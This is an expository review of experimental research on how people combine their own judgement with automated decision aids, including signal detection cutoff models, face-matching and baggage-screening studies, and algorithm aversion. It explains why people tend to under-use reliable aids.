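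Bartlett and McCarley tentatively prefer the contingent-cutoff model, because they think it unlikely that people share no tendency in how they use an aid. They also write that every participant was too cautious in moving their cutoff. But the intervals they report are for group averages, and a group can be too cautious on average even if some of its members are not. The average shortfall is the same size whichever model is right.

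### Telling people how sure the aid is

An obvious remedy is to show people when the aid is confident and when it is close to guessing. This could have helped a great deal in the dot task. Even a crude rule, such as following the aid when its confidence was high and otherwise trusting one's own eyes, would have used some of the extra information.

The participants seem to have ignored the strength figures. The aid raised d′ by 0.55 when it gave only a colour, compared with 0.48 in the first experiment, when it also gave the figures. The 95 percent interval for this difference runs from −0.27 to 0.41, so the comparison cannot rule out a modest benefit from the figures, but any such benefit was small compared with what people could have gained. The points in the third experiment did not noticeably improve people's use of the aid either, though a larger sample might have shown an improvement.

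Perhaps the numbers were hard to interpret. The instructions explained that a higher number was better, but not how much better a 2.14 was than a 0.5. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley therefore tried other ways of presenting the same kind of judgement. The formats, listed in Bartlett's *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), were raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios, verbal descriptions, and verbal descriptions combined with a position on the screen. Likelihood ratios come closest to doing the calculation for the user, since they show how strongly the aid's evidence favours one colour. People did better with the aid than without it, but they used it very inefficiently in every format.

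### Better aids and harder tasks

All these experiments used an aid that was right 93 percent of the time. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2020) tested aids that were right 60, 85 or 96 percent of the time. Only the 85 and 96 percent aids improved people's performance. But compared with the best possible use of each aid, people did almost perfectly with the 60 percent aid and very poorly with the more reliable ones.

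This does not mean that they understood the poor aid better. An aid that is right 60 percent of the time can raise the accuracy of someone with a d′ of 2.2 only from 86.4 to 86.8 percent. If she ignores it completely, she falls just 0.4 percentage points short of the best use and looks like a nearly perfect user. Ignoring the 96 percent aid in the same way would leave her more than 10 points short, because that aid could help her much more.

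*Ironic efficiency* varied only the quality of the aid. *Leaving money on the table*, the most direct test of when under-use is worst, also varied the difficulty of the task. In its experiment, 127 people judged signals with and without an aid, and both the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty differed between people. On average, every group fell short of the best use, and the shortfall was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. Under-using the aid substantially reduced accuracy.

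People make more mistakes on a hard task, but that alone would not produce this result. The researchers calculated the best possible aided performance from people's unaided sensitivity and the aid's hit and false-alarm rates (*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*), so when people are worse at detecting the signal on their own, the standard they are compared with is lower too. The calculation assumes that people look as carefully with the aid as without it. If they looked less carefully on the aided trials, some of the shortfall would come from lost sensitivity and some from giving the aid too little weight.

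The study attributes the pattern to people not relying more on the aid as the aid gets better or the task gets harder. The contingent-cutoff model lets us calculate how much this failure would reduce accuracy. Suppose two people each keep their cutoffs at −0.57 and +0.57, about the average in the dot experiments, whichever aid they have. Without an aid, one has a d′ of 2.2 and is right 86.4 percent of the time, while the other, whose task is harder, has a d′ of 1 and is right 69.1 percent of the time.

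| Person's own d′ | The aid is right | Best cutoffs | Correct with cutoffs of ±0.57 | Correct with the best cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 60% | ±0.18 | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| 2.2 | 85% | ±0.79 | 91.5% | 91.8% |
| 2.2 | 96% | ±1.44 | 94.3% | 96.9% |
| 1 | 60% | ±0.41 | 70.3% | 70.5% |
| 1 | 85% | ±1.73 | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| 1 | 96% | ±3.18 | 84.2% | 96.0% |

Cutoffs of ±0.57 give too much weight to the 60 percent aid and too little to the others. So a person who never adjusts them can over-use a bad aid and under-use a good one, the pattern Meyer and Kuchar found in earlier experiments. The loss is largest, at almost 12 points, when the best aid is paired with the harder task.

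Real people will show the same pattern if they adjust too little, even if they are not this rigid. The pattern is awkward for anyone deciding where to install an aid, because an organisation has most to gain from one when the task is hard and the aid is reliable.

### Knives and faces

*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) reports a more realistic test than inspecting dot images. People looked for a knife in coloured X-ray images of passengers' bags. They worked alone and with an aid that was right 93 percent of the time and gave its answer as a short text.

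Their performance was closest to that of the coin-flip rule, the least efficient of those tested. It was also well below what people had achieved with the dots, so a designer who had forecast it from probability matching would have expected too much. Three experiments varied when the aid's answer appeared relative to the image, how certain people could be about the target, and how often a bag contained a knife. None of these changes much affected how well people used the aid.

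The results suggest that people used the aid even less efficiently when searching a crowded bag than when judging a colour. One might expect a screener to defer to the aid more often when searching a bag, because she can miss a knife by never looking at the right spot, and she then has no evidence of her own against the aid's warning.

Face matching is even closer to the work people do with machines today. At many international airports, an electronic gate compares the traveller's face with the passport photograph, and a human operator watches for errors. According to *Automated face recognition assists with low prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), people in such arrangements are meant to correct the system's mistakes before anyone acts on them.

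*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) tested whether people can do this. In five online experiments, adults in the UK decided whether two photographs showed the same person. They judged 84 pairs alone and then another 84, either alone again or after seeing a simulated system's decision. The simulation was based on how a real neural network performed on the same photographs. The more accurate versions were right on 97.6, 92.9 or 90.5 percent of the pairs, or all but 2, 6 or 8 of the 84.

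People's sensitivity improved a good deal with these systems, by between 0.71 and 1.28 on Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in units of the variation between people and is unrelated to d′. But they consistently did worse than the system would have done alone. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, later reanalysed the data using benchmark rules like those in the dot study. The participants' performance was again closest to that of the least efficient rules.

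In the last experiment, one version of the system made mistakes only on pairs that people find easy, where human accuracy is above 89 percent. This should have been an ideal combination, because people could usually judge correctly the pairs that the system got wrong. Participants still left many of the system's mistakes uncorrected and overruled many of its correct decisions.

Even someone who makes the best use of an alert, like the factory inspector at her ideal cutoffs, can let most of its mistakes through, so the uncorrected mistakes do not necessarily show over-use. People had better evidence on the easy face pairs than the inspector had, and should have caught more. Still, it is hard to improve on a system this accurate by overruling it. With 8 wrong decisions and 76 correct ones, a person who catches every mistake gains nothing if she also overturns 8 of the correct decisions.

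Some studies of face matching have found that people follow the machine too readily. Carragher and Hancock describe two earlier experiments in which fictitious systems were right only 60 or 50 percent of the time, and people's judgements moved towards the system's label even when it was wrong. A label that is right half the time in a two-way choice carries no information, so people should give it no weight. These results are consistent with under-use of accurate systems, since we would expect both if people gave good and bad aids similar weight.

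McCarley and his collaborators did most of the work with the benchmark rules, so more studies from other laboratories would be useful. The face-matching data somewhat reduce the risk that the findings reflect a peculiarity of one group's methods, because Carragher and Hancock designed those experiments and collected the results before the reanalysis.

### Speed as well as accuracy

An aid could also be worthwhile because it makes people faster. If it halves the time someone takes to answer without making them more accurate, d′ does not measure that benefit.

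Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, looked for such a gain. Students in Taiwan decided as fast as they could whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. The shapes were easy or difficult to classify. In separate sessions the students worked alone, with an aid that was right 82 percent of the time, or with one that was right 50 percent.

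The researchers compared the whole distribution of response times with and without an aid, using a ratio called the capacity coefficient:

C(t) = ln F_unaided(t) / ln F_aided(t)

Here F(t) is the proportion of responses made by time t. If people have given 50 percent of their answers by 600 milliseconds when working alone and 60 percent when working with an aid, C is −0.69 divided by −0.51, or about 1.36. A value above 1 means people are faster with the aid, and a value below 1 means it slows them down.

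People took about as long with the aid as they did alone when it was right (the coefficient did not differ reliably from 1), but they slowed down in the easy task when it was wrong. Correct answers also took longer on average with the 50 percent aid than without an aid, so people seem to have spent time on useless advice. The 82 percent aid did little for accuracy. In the difficult task, it raised the proportion of correct answers by about one percentage point, with an interval that included zero.

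Zhang and colleagues excluded four students who answered incorrectly more than half the time when the 82 percent aid was wrong about difficult shapes. They took these errors as a sign that the students weren't engaging with the task. But someone who sensibly followed a good aid on shapes she could hardly tell apart would make the same errors, so Zhang and colleagues may have excluded some of the people who used the aid most.

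In a second experiment, 36 other students completed trials with each of the two aids and without an aid, in random order. The 82 percent aid improved accuracy on the difficult shapes more clearly than in the first experiment, but people were slightly slower with it than alone. Wrong advice from either aid slowed them down. Neither experiment found an overall time saving that could make up for under-use.

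The results on difficulty were mixed. In the first experiment, students used the aids more efficiently in the difficult task than in the easy one, but in the second experiment they did not. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier response-time study that found more efficient use in the easier task, and another that found no effect of difficulty.

*Leaving money on the table* found that people used aids least efficiently on the hardest task. This and the result of the first of their experiments can both be true of the same person, because the capacity coefficient compares people with their own unaided speed, while *Leaving money on the table* compares them with the best use of the aid. With the 96 percent aid and fixed cutoffs of ±0.57, a person doing the easier task gains about 8 percentage points over working alone and stays about 3 below the best use of the aid. On the harder task, the gain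 is about 15 points and the shortfall about 12.

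## Do people combine the evidence by a poor rule?

An inspector could know exactly how accurate her light is and still give it too little weight, because she also has to combine its signal with what she sees. According to Bartlett and McCarley, to make perfect use of an aid that reports how strong its evidence is, she would need to know how her own impressions vary for each kind of item, how the aid's readings vary, and which of the two is more sensitive and by how much. Then she would have to work out a weighted average every time. Hardly anyone can do this, so researchers have looked for simpler rules that people might follow.

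### Cutoffs that move too little

One explanation is that people move their cutoffs in the right direction but not far enough. In signal detection experiments without an automated aid, people also adjust their cutoffs too little when the experimenter changes how common the signal is or how many points each outcome earns. Bartlett and McCarley cite this older finding, known as "sluggish beta", as a reason to think their own participants adjusted their cutoffs too little.

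In the contingent-cutoff model, an alert only changes the probability of an event. An inspector who responds too weakly to a red light should therefore respond just as weakly if her supervisor says that 82 percent of a batch is defective. If she does, under-use may have little to do with how people feel about machines.

"Not far enough" could mean different things, and each predicts a different result. If people always moved their cutoffs half as far as they should, they would lose slightly less accuracy on a harder task. With an aid that is right 96 percent of the time, someone with a d′ of 2.2 would be right 95.3 percent of the time instead of 96.9, and someone with a d′ of 1 would be right 94.8 percent of the time instead of 96.0. *Leaving money on the table* found a larger loss on the harder task, which fits better with cutoffs that hardly change with the aid or the task.

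### Cutoffs on some trials, deference on others

The dot experiments could not distinguish sluggish cutoffs from random deference, in which a person follows the aid in some disagreements no matter how sure she is of her own answer. Bartlett and McCarley suggested telling the two apart by how strong a person's own evidence is when she overrules the aid. Someone with two cutoffs will overrule it mainly when her evidence is strong, but someone who defers on random trials will overrule it just as often when her evidence is weak.

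*Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) compared the models in two experiments that used numbers instead of images. Participants saw varying readings and judged whether they came from a signal or noise. The average readings for signal and noise differed between groups of participants, which made the task harder for some groups than others.

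In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley adapted this task to study attention. Each trial showed four three-digit numbers, such as 512, 525, 506 and 516, drawn from one of two overlapping bell curves. People had to estimate the average in their heads to decide which curve the numbers came from, and they made random errors in their estimates. With a task like this, researchers know how strong the displayed evidence was on every trial.

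Tikhomirov and colleagues found that a mixture of sluggish cutoffs and random deference fit the answers best. In this mixture, a person chooses at random on each trial between using her two cutoffs and using the deference strategy. The researchers conclude that people use aids inefficiently in more than one way. Kneeland and Houpt (2021), in *Do people use all information*, also found signs that people making fast decisions use both the aid and the signal over a series of trials, perhaps by alternating between them.

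The mixture model doesn't explain why someone would switch. Their attention may wander. In Gyles and colleagues' own model, which covers a task without an aid, people sometimes stop attending to the readings and guess. With an aid available, a person whose attention had lapsed might copy its answer, which would look like deference in the data. Teaching people to move their cutoffs further would not help on those trials.

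### Following the aid as often as it is right

Probability matching is one kind of random deference. People do match probabilities in some tasks with alarms. Bartlett and McCarley cite experiments in which participants did so when they had only the alarm, not the underlying information.

In the dot task, participants could see the images, and probability matching predicted their overall sensitivity well but their cutoffs badly. People can use an aid in very different ways and still be right about equally often. For example, a person with a d′ of 2.2, judging on her own, would disagree with the 93 percent aid on about 18 of 100 images. If she matched probabilities, she would overrule it on only 1 or 2 of those and be right 92.8 percent of the time. If she used cutoffs of ±0.57, close to the average that Bartlett and McCarley estimated, she would overrule it on about 9 images. She would be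 right on roughly half of those, because she would overrule the aid only when her own evidence was fairly strong. Her overall accuracy would be 93.6 percent.

The two people look quite different when we separate the trials by the aid's answer. In the contingent-cutoff model, matching probabilities is equivalent to using cutoffs of about ±1.95, more than three times as far from zero as the cutoffs people used.

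Probability matching doesn't explain their caution either. Cutoffs of ±1.95 are further out than that person's best cutoffs, about ±1.2, so people who matched probabilities would follow the aid too readily. They would also lose accuracy because they would overrule it regardless of how sure they were.

### Mistakes that cost too little to notice

People might stop short of the best cutoffs because they gain little by going further. With her best cutoffs of ±1.95, the factory inspector earns an average of 0.707 points per item. If she moves them only half as far, to ±0.975, she earns 0.648, which is just under 3 points less over 50 items. If she ignored the light, she would earn about 22 points less than with her best cutoffs over the same 50 items. Moving the cutoffs halfway therefore brings 87 percent of the benefit of using the light.

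Decision researchers call this a flat maximum, because a graph of the payoff is nearly level around the best setting. Bartlett and McCarley make the related point that weighting several pieces of evidence imperfectly usually does only modest harm, and they cite 1970s papers by Dawes and Corrigan and by Wainer in support. A flat maximum could also help explain sluggish cutoffs in tasks without an aid, if moving the cutoff part of the way to the best setting brings most of the gain in those tasks too.

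The inspector learns after each item whether she was right, but this hardly helps. Her decisions with the half-shifted cutoffs differ from the best ones on only about 4 items in 50. On those items she overrules the light when she should have followed it, yet she turns out to be right more than a third of the time. Her total score is no better a guide, because if she tried each pair of cutoffs on a separate batch of 50 items, the worse pair would score higher about a third of the time. She would need about 1,100 items with each pair for the better one to score higher 95 percent of the time.

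This explains why people don't learn to use the light better, but not why they under-use it rather than over-use it. Over-use loses the inspector even fewer points. If she always followed the light, she would lose less than half a point over 50 items. A flat maximum leads to under-use only if people start near the cutoff they would use without the light, move outwards from there, and stop when moving further no longer seems to improve their score.

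Even then, the flat maximum explains only part of the shortfall, since people in the dot experiments did worse than their average cutoffs would predict. On a hard task with a very good aid, small shifts in the cutoffs can also lose many correct answers. With a d′ of 1 and an aid that is right 96 percent of the time, someone who keeps her cutoffs at ±0.57 could gain more than 10 correct answers per 100 by moving them halfway to the best ones. She should notice a gain that large, yet under-use is worst in these conditions, so some people apparently stop adjusting their cutoffs well before accuracy levels off.

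### How advice enters a decision over time

The contingent-cutoff model leaves out what happens between seeing an alert and pressing a button. Evidence-accumulation models fill this gap by treating a decision as a process that takes time. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which evidence for each possible answer builds up at its own rate, and the person gives the answer whose evidence reaches a threshold first. A higher threshold makes people slower but more accurate. Researchers fit the model to both the answers and the response times, so they can tell a cautious person from one who is bad at the task.

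Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, applied this model to a simulated air traffic control task. Participants watched two aircraft approach an intersection and had 8 seconds to judge whether they would pass too close. Each of 24 people made 2,400 decisions, half of them with an aid that was right 90 percent of the time. When the advice was correct, people were right 94 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for matched aircraft pairs without advice. When the advice was wrong, they were right 73 percent of the time.

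Advice could affect the race by speeding up the evidence for the recommended answer or by slowing the evidence for the other one. According to the model, people mainly used it to slow the other answer. This could explain why they don't simply copy an aid that is better than they are, because slowing "no conflict" cannot make "conflict" win by itself. A person who uses advice this way always needs some evidence of her own.

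But the payments in this experiment encouraged people to be wary. Accepting a wrong recommendation cost nine times as much as rejecting a correct one. With those payments, a person should accept a recommendation only if it is at least 83 percent likely to be right, compared with 50 percent if both mistakes cost the same. The best shift in the person's cutoffs is then about a quarter as large. Participants didn't know the exact figures, but they were told that accepting wrong advice would cost much more than rejecting correct advice. Their reluctance to act on advice alone may therefore have been a sensible response to the payments, and we cannot assume that people behave the same way when both mistakes cost the same.

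How people use advice also depends on how good it is. *Automated decision aids* (2023) compared aids that were right 75 and 95 percent of the time in the same kind of task. People treated the weaker aid mostly as an adviser, but they added the stronger aid's advice directly to their evidence for the recommended answer. The stronger aid also had larger effects on their answers and response times. So people do adjust to an aid's reliability, and their cutoffs are not completely fixed, although these results do not show whether they adjust enough. People who used advice more directly also trusted the aid more, which suggests that the rule a person follows is hard to separate from her attitude to the aid.

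If a poor rule for combining evidence were the only problem, people should use human advice just as badly. The results are mixed. In two experiments, *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* found that evidence built up equally fast whether the advice came from a human or an AI. But *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that people working with an aid were much less efficient than pairs of people working together. However, two people can often discuss how sure they are, which may give them an advantage unrelated to attitudes to machines.

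### When person and aid see the same things

In most of these experiments, the aid's errors were unrelated to the participants' own. Perhaps people discount the aid out of habit, because in everyday life two observers often make the same mistakes, which makes a second opinion worth less than it seems. But that would not justify being cautious about an aid that is much more accurate than they are.

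In 2022, researchers tested the effect of correlation. Participants judged numerical readings with and without an aid, whose observations were correlated with their own in one condition and uncorrelated in the other. They used the aid about equally efficiently in both conditions, and the contingent-cutoff model described their performance accurately in each. Independent errors in laboratory tasks therefore don't seem to explain why people look inefficient.

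People can take correlation into account when they see all the evidence themselves. In *Normative evidence weighing and accumulation in correlated environments*, observers saw a new pair of stars every fifth of a second and judged whether their source was on the left or the right of the screen. The correlation between the positions of the two stars varied. Observers weighted the evidence almost as they should have, though they slightly misjudged the strength of the correlation. So a general inability to weigh evidence does not explain why people under-use alerts. People may find it harder to combine something they see with a verdict given in words or numbers.

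### Can a better display help?

If people under-use aids because the calculation is too hard, a display that does part of it should help. In the dot task, a reading of "Orange 0.5" meant the image was about 4.5 times as likely to be orange as blue, and "Orange 2.14" meant it was about 600 times as likely.

Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, gave people likelihood ratios instead of the aid's raw readings, and performance hardly changed. People can use a likelihood ratio without knowing how the aid's readings vary, so not knowing this was probably not what held them back. They still had to judge the strength of their own evidence and combine it with the aid's.

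People may also have ignored the strength figures to avoid the effort of reading and remembering a number on every trial, as Bartlett and McCarley suggest in their earlier paper. A new format would not help much if people skip the number however it is shown.

Likelihood alarms, which have a few levels such as "warning" and "caution", require less effort than a precise figure. Bartlett and McCarley list several studies in which people did better with graded signals than with yes-or-no ones, including one with a four-level alarm and one that ranked possible target locations on five levels. They also list studies that found no benefit, such as Wickens and Colcombe's work on collision alerts.

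Du, Huang and Yang (2019) argue in *Not all information is equal* that studies that tell people how likely an aid is to be right have had mixed results partly because they give people different kinds of figures. In their experiment, 60 people kept simulated drones on course with a joystick while checking photographs for threats with the help of an automated detector. People who knew the detector's predictive values or its overall accuracy relied on it more appropriately and scored higher than people who knew its hit and correct-rejection rates. Most people find it very difficult to turn those rates into predictive values.

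So a hard calculation can cause some of the inefficiency, and designers can remove the calculation by giving people the predictive value. But this cannot explain the under-use in the dot task, where people already had that value. The task treated both colours alike, so the 93 percent in the instructions was the chance that the aid's answer was right, which is the most useful single figure to have.

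Graded alarms might even do harm when an aid is very accurate. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, a 2026 study of subway baggage checks, compared a two-level "danger/safe" alarm with a four-level one ranging from "danger" to "safe". With the two-level alarm, people's d′ rose as the system's reliability increased from 70 to 80 to 90 percent. With the four-level alarm, it rose between 70 and 80 percent but fell at 90. The study suggests that ambiguous messages such as "possible-safe" needlessly complicate decisions when the system is highly reliable.

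The analysis included only 18 people, 6 at each level of reliability. Each person used both kinds of alarm, so the comparison between alarms is safer than the comparison between reliability levels. The drop at 90 percent could mean that the six people in that group were worse at using graded alarms. Participants at 70 percent reliability preferred the four-level alarm and rated it as more competent and reliable. Those at 90 percent were most willing to rely on a system that hid "safe" images and passed only the dangerous ones to a human to check.

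## Do people misjudge the alert or themselves?

An inspector who combined evidence perfectly would still under-use a good light if she underrated the light or overrated herself. In the dot experiments, people with a d′ of about 2.2 worked with an aid that was right 93 percent of the time, and their cutoffs averaged about ±0.57. Under the contingent-cutoff model, people who combined evidence perfectly would choose those cutoffs if they believed that the aid was right only 78 percent of the time, or that their own d′ was 4.5, which would make them right 99 percent of the time without any aid.

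Participants working alone were right about 84 percent of the time. Since they knew the aid's accuracy and had feedback on their own accuracy, a typical participant is unlikely to have been that wrong about either figure. Smaller errors in both figures could add up, but even someone who thought the aid was right 85 percent of the time would need to think she was right 94 percent of the time herself.

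### Trust against self-confidence

According to the "confidence versus trust" hypothesis, a person follows an aid when she trusts it more than she trusts her own ability, and otherwise does the task herself. Under-use could come from too little trust in the aid, too much self-confidence, or both. Psychologists have often found that people overestimate their performance, especially on difficult tasks. Such overconfidence would fit the finding in *Leaving money on the table* that people fall furthest short of the best use of an aid when the task is hard.

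*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) tested the hypothesis with 80 students at Tel Aviv University. The students used the length of vertical bars to judge whether each product was faulty. Half of the products were. Students won 10 points for a correct decision and lost 10 for a wrong one, and each point was a ticket in a cash lottery. The aid showed either a red bar marked "Sort out" or a green bar marked "Pass".

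Half the students had an aid that was right 90 percent of the time (d′ = 2.6), and the other half had one that was right 70 percent of the time (d′ = 1.05). The researchers chose the bar lengths so that the students' own ability would fall between the two aids', and it averaged a d′ of 1.79, or about 81 percent correct. Half of each group learned after every decision whether they had been right, while the others learned this only during practice. Practice was 60 trials alone and 80 with the aid, and the main test was 60 alone and then 200 with the aid.

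Students rated their confidence in their own decisions at 3.48 on a scale from 1 to 5, and their trust in the better aid at 3.35. The difference was small enough to be chance, yet this aid made only about half as many mistakes as the students did. This is the most direct evidence that people misjudge an alert or themselves, though it doesn't show which. The comparison also works only if a 3 for trust means the same as a 3 for confidence.

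The table shows the results of the aided trials. The fifth and last columns give the contingent-cutoff model's values for a person with a d′ of 1.79.

| Aid and feedback | Trust | Confidence | Cutoff difference | Aid accuracy that would justify this weight | Joint d′ | Best possible d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% aid, feedback | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 89% | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 90% aid, no feedback | 3.3 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 78% | 2.0 | 2.8 |
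| 70% aid, feedback | 2.1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 73% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 70% aid, no feedback | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 65% | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The results mostly did not support the hypothesis. Students trusted the weaker aid less than they trusted themselves, but they still used it. Those who were more confident after working alone did not use the aids less. Students who trusted their aid more after practice relied on it more when it showed green (a correlation of 0.31), but they did not comply more when it showed red. The 0.31 probably overstates the effect of trust, because it pools students with different aids. Students trusted the better aid more and relied on it more, and that difference alone would produce a correlation of about 0.25.

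### What feedback repaired

With the better aid, feedback brought the students' cutoffs close to the best ones and raised their joint d′ from 2.0 to 2.5. They would still have done slightly better by copying the aid. Differences between students explain some of the remaining loss, but probably not all of it. If half had used cutoffs of ±0.5 and half ±1.7, roughly the variation in the real group, their average d′ would have been about 2.6.

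The paper's abstract reports that feedback also increased trust, but the results show no such effect. Feedback did not make students less confident either. They were more confident in their aided decisions with feedback, although this rating may include their confidence in the aid. Feedback therefore changed how students used the aid but did not measurably change how much they trusted it, which is a good reason to distinguish under-use from under-trust.

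With the weaker aid, feedback did not improve performance. Wiczorek and Meyer think these students should have ignored the aid, and call their behaviour over-use because their d′ was lower with the aid than without it. But in the contingent-cutoff model, people should give even a weaker aid some weight, and the students gave it about the right amount. Their cutoffs should have given them a d′ of about 2.0, but they reached only 1.6. They may have copied the aid at random on some trials, or looked at the bars less carefully. They may also have been tired, since the aided trials always came last. The study can't rule this out because no group did those trials without the aid.

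Feedback does not reliably correct under-use. Participants in the dot experiments under-used their aid even though they received feedback after every trial. Wiczorek and Meyer's students had more practice with their aid, which may explain part of the difference between the studies.

People also often get incomplete feedback at work. Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* describes a model of a doctor who supervises a machine. She finds out whether the machine was right only when she acts, for example by ordering a biopsy. In some situations, she never learns that the machine is better than she is and keeps overruling it.

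Suppose the factory checks only the items that the inspector rejects, and she gives the light half the weight she should. Over 10,000 items, she accepts about 465 despite a red light. Half of those are defective, but she never finds out. She could judge everything she sees well and still not discover that she gives the light too little weight.

### Seeing a machine make mistakes

Another explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect. Dzindolet and colleagues argued in 2002 that a machine's errors stand out because they violate this expectation, and that people then use the machine less. If so, the same mistake should reduce people's reliance on a machine more than their reliance on a human.

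In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. In the first, 361 people used application data to predict how successful business students had been. Each person first saw how accurate the model was on 15 applicants, how accurate they were themselves, both, or neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for 10 more applicants.

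People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than they were. Across the five studies, 83 percent of those who saw both the model and a human make forecasts saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. The effect also appeared when people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, a task in which human errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

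In the first study, people's confidence in the model fell from about 3.1 to 2.6 out of 5 after they saw it make mistakes. Their confidence in themselves stayed at about 2.6 whether or not they saw their own mistakes. So seeing errors made people about equally confident in both forecasters, which doesn't explain why they mostly chose themselves. Most people who reported equal confidence in the two chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform.

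One of the studies also gives better evidence for the role of self-confidence than Wiczorek and Meyer did. When people needed only to come within 20 percentiles of the right answer to earn money, they were more confident in their own forecasts and less willing to use the model's. Their confidence in the model did not change.

Dietvorst and colleagues mention in a footnote that similar studies before the first airline study had produced weaker results, so they repeated the airline study with 1,036 people, and the effect held. Among people who had seen the model do better, the effect was statistically unclear in the original study but clear in the larger one.

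It is uncertain how far these results apply to alerts. People had to choose a single forecaster for every case, so they couldn't give the model partial weight. And participants in the dot experiments under-used their aid even though they knew it was imperfect.

### What later experiments found

*Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people dislike algorithms in general or react to their mistakes. In an online forecasting task with 452 people, participants relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers whose performance they had not seen. After seeing an algorithm err, they relied on it less, unless they saw that it could learn. In *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025), which reports five studies with 1,167 people, just labelling an algorithm "learning" increased its use.

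The size of the mistake matters too. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports that people stopped avoiding an artificial forecaster as the error they learned about became smaller. This makes the explanation less convincing for very accurate alerts.

Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, looked for the effect over time. Their 87 participants managed flood defences and forecast a river's level in ten rounds. After making a forecast they saw advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human expert, and could revise their answer. Both groups saw the same numbers, and the first piece of advice was badly wrong. The researchers measured

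weight of advice = |final forecast − first forecast| / |advice − first forecast|

If someone first forecasts 200 cm, sees advice of 240 cm and settles on 216 cm, the weight on the advice is 16/40, or 0.4. Right after the bad advice, people did not turn away from the algorithm more than from the expert, and their use of the algorithm then grew faster. The sample was too small to rule out a modest aversion to the algorithm. But on average people moved less than halfway towards either adviser, with a weight of 0.40 for the algorithm and 0.31 for the expert.

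That is typical of research on advice. Leffrang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people moved about 30 to 35 percent of the way towards advice, when averaging the two opinions would have moved them 50 percent. A common explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. An inspector may similarly give too much weight to the item she can see, whether the second opinion comes from a light or a colleague.

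Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguished people who think algorithms are less able than humans from people who dislike using them. In her model, an evaluator approves an answer if its expected quality exceeds a personal threshold for that source. Someone may therefore reject an algorithm's answer while believing it is as good as a human's. In a preregistered experiment, participants judged answers to economic questions that supposedly came from economists or chatbots. They did not favour the economists, so the experiment found no sign of either kind of bias.

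Large reviews also give little support to the idea that people have a fixed aversion to machines. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 effects from 76,142 people and concluded that resistance to AI depends strongly on context, changes quickly and often results from how researchers study it. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a review of 442 effects, proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. A factory light meets the second condition because inspecting metal parts requires no personal treatment, but it meets the first only if the inspector realises that the light is more capable than she is.

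*Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combined 32 experiments on remedies for aversion and found a small overall effect of 0.23.

### False alarms and misses

People may react mainly to one kind of mistake. In the older account that Wickens and Colcombe describe, false alarms reduce compliance (the "cry wolf" effect), while misses reduce reliance. Experiments by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley in 2007 suggested that false alarms do more damage because they reduce both. Each aid in those experiments made only false alarms or only misses, so either its silence or its alarms were always right, and the result might have depended on that.

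In the digit-search experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, every aid produced both false alarms and misses, and false alarms still reduced reliance. Participants received feedback after every trial and both cues were equally visible, so false alarms were not simply easier to notice. But each comparison involved only about 30 students.

*No tendency for human operators to agree with automation whose response bias matches their own* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2018) found no general difference when participants screened simulated baggage with an aid that tended to make either false alarms or misses. A points system encouraged some participants to declare a threat readily and others to hold back, but participants did not prefer an aid that shared their tendency. They detected targets faster with the aid that tended to miss them, but the speed and accuracy results did not show that false alarms were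 worse overall. Bartlett, whose thesis includes this experiment, concludes that the earlier effect may be less robust than it seemed.

The aid in that experiment was right 95 percent of the time, whereas red cues were wrong a quarter of the time for the digit-search students who stopped relying on green cues. False alarms may therefore reduce reliance only when they are fairly common. Wickens and Colcombe's pilots are a counterexample, because they tracked better with the alert that gave more false alarms. However, they could benefit from not checking the traffic display even if they didn't fully believe the alert.

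### What changes with practice

If people under-use an alert because they don't yet know how good it is, they should use it more as they gain experience. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, observed such an increase. In their study, 41 students kept a drifting circle on a target while checking photographs for people who might be threats. An aid announced "danger" or "safe", but the students had to leave the tracking display to check the photographs themselves. The "danger" announcements were right 70 percent of the time and the "safe" announcements 84 percent.

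Over 100 trials, the share of alarms that students followed without checking rose from 29 to 54 percent, and the share of silences they accepted without checking rose from 44 to 65 percent. They got better at tracking but not at detecting threats, so using the aid more helped them by saving time.

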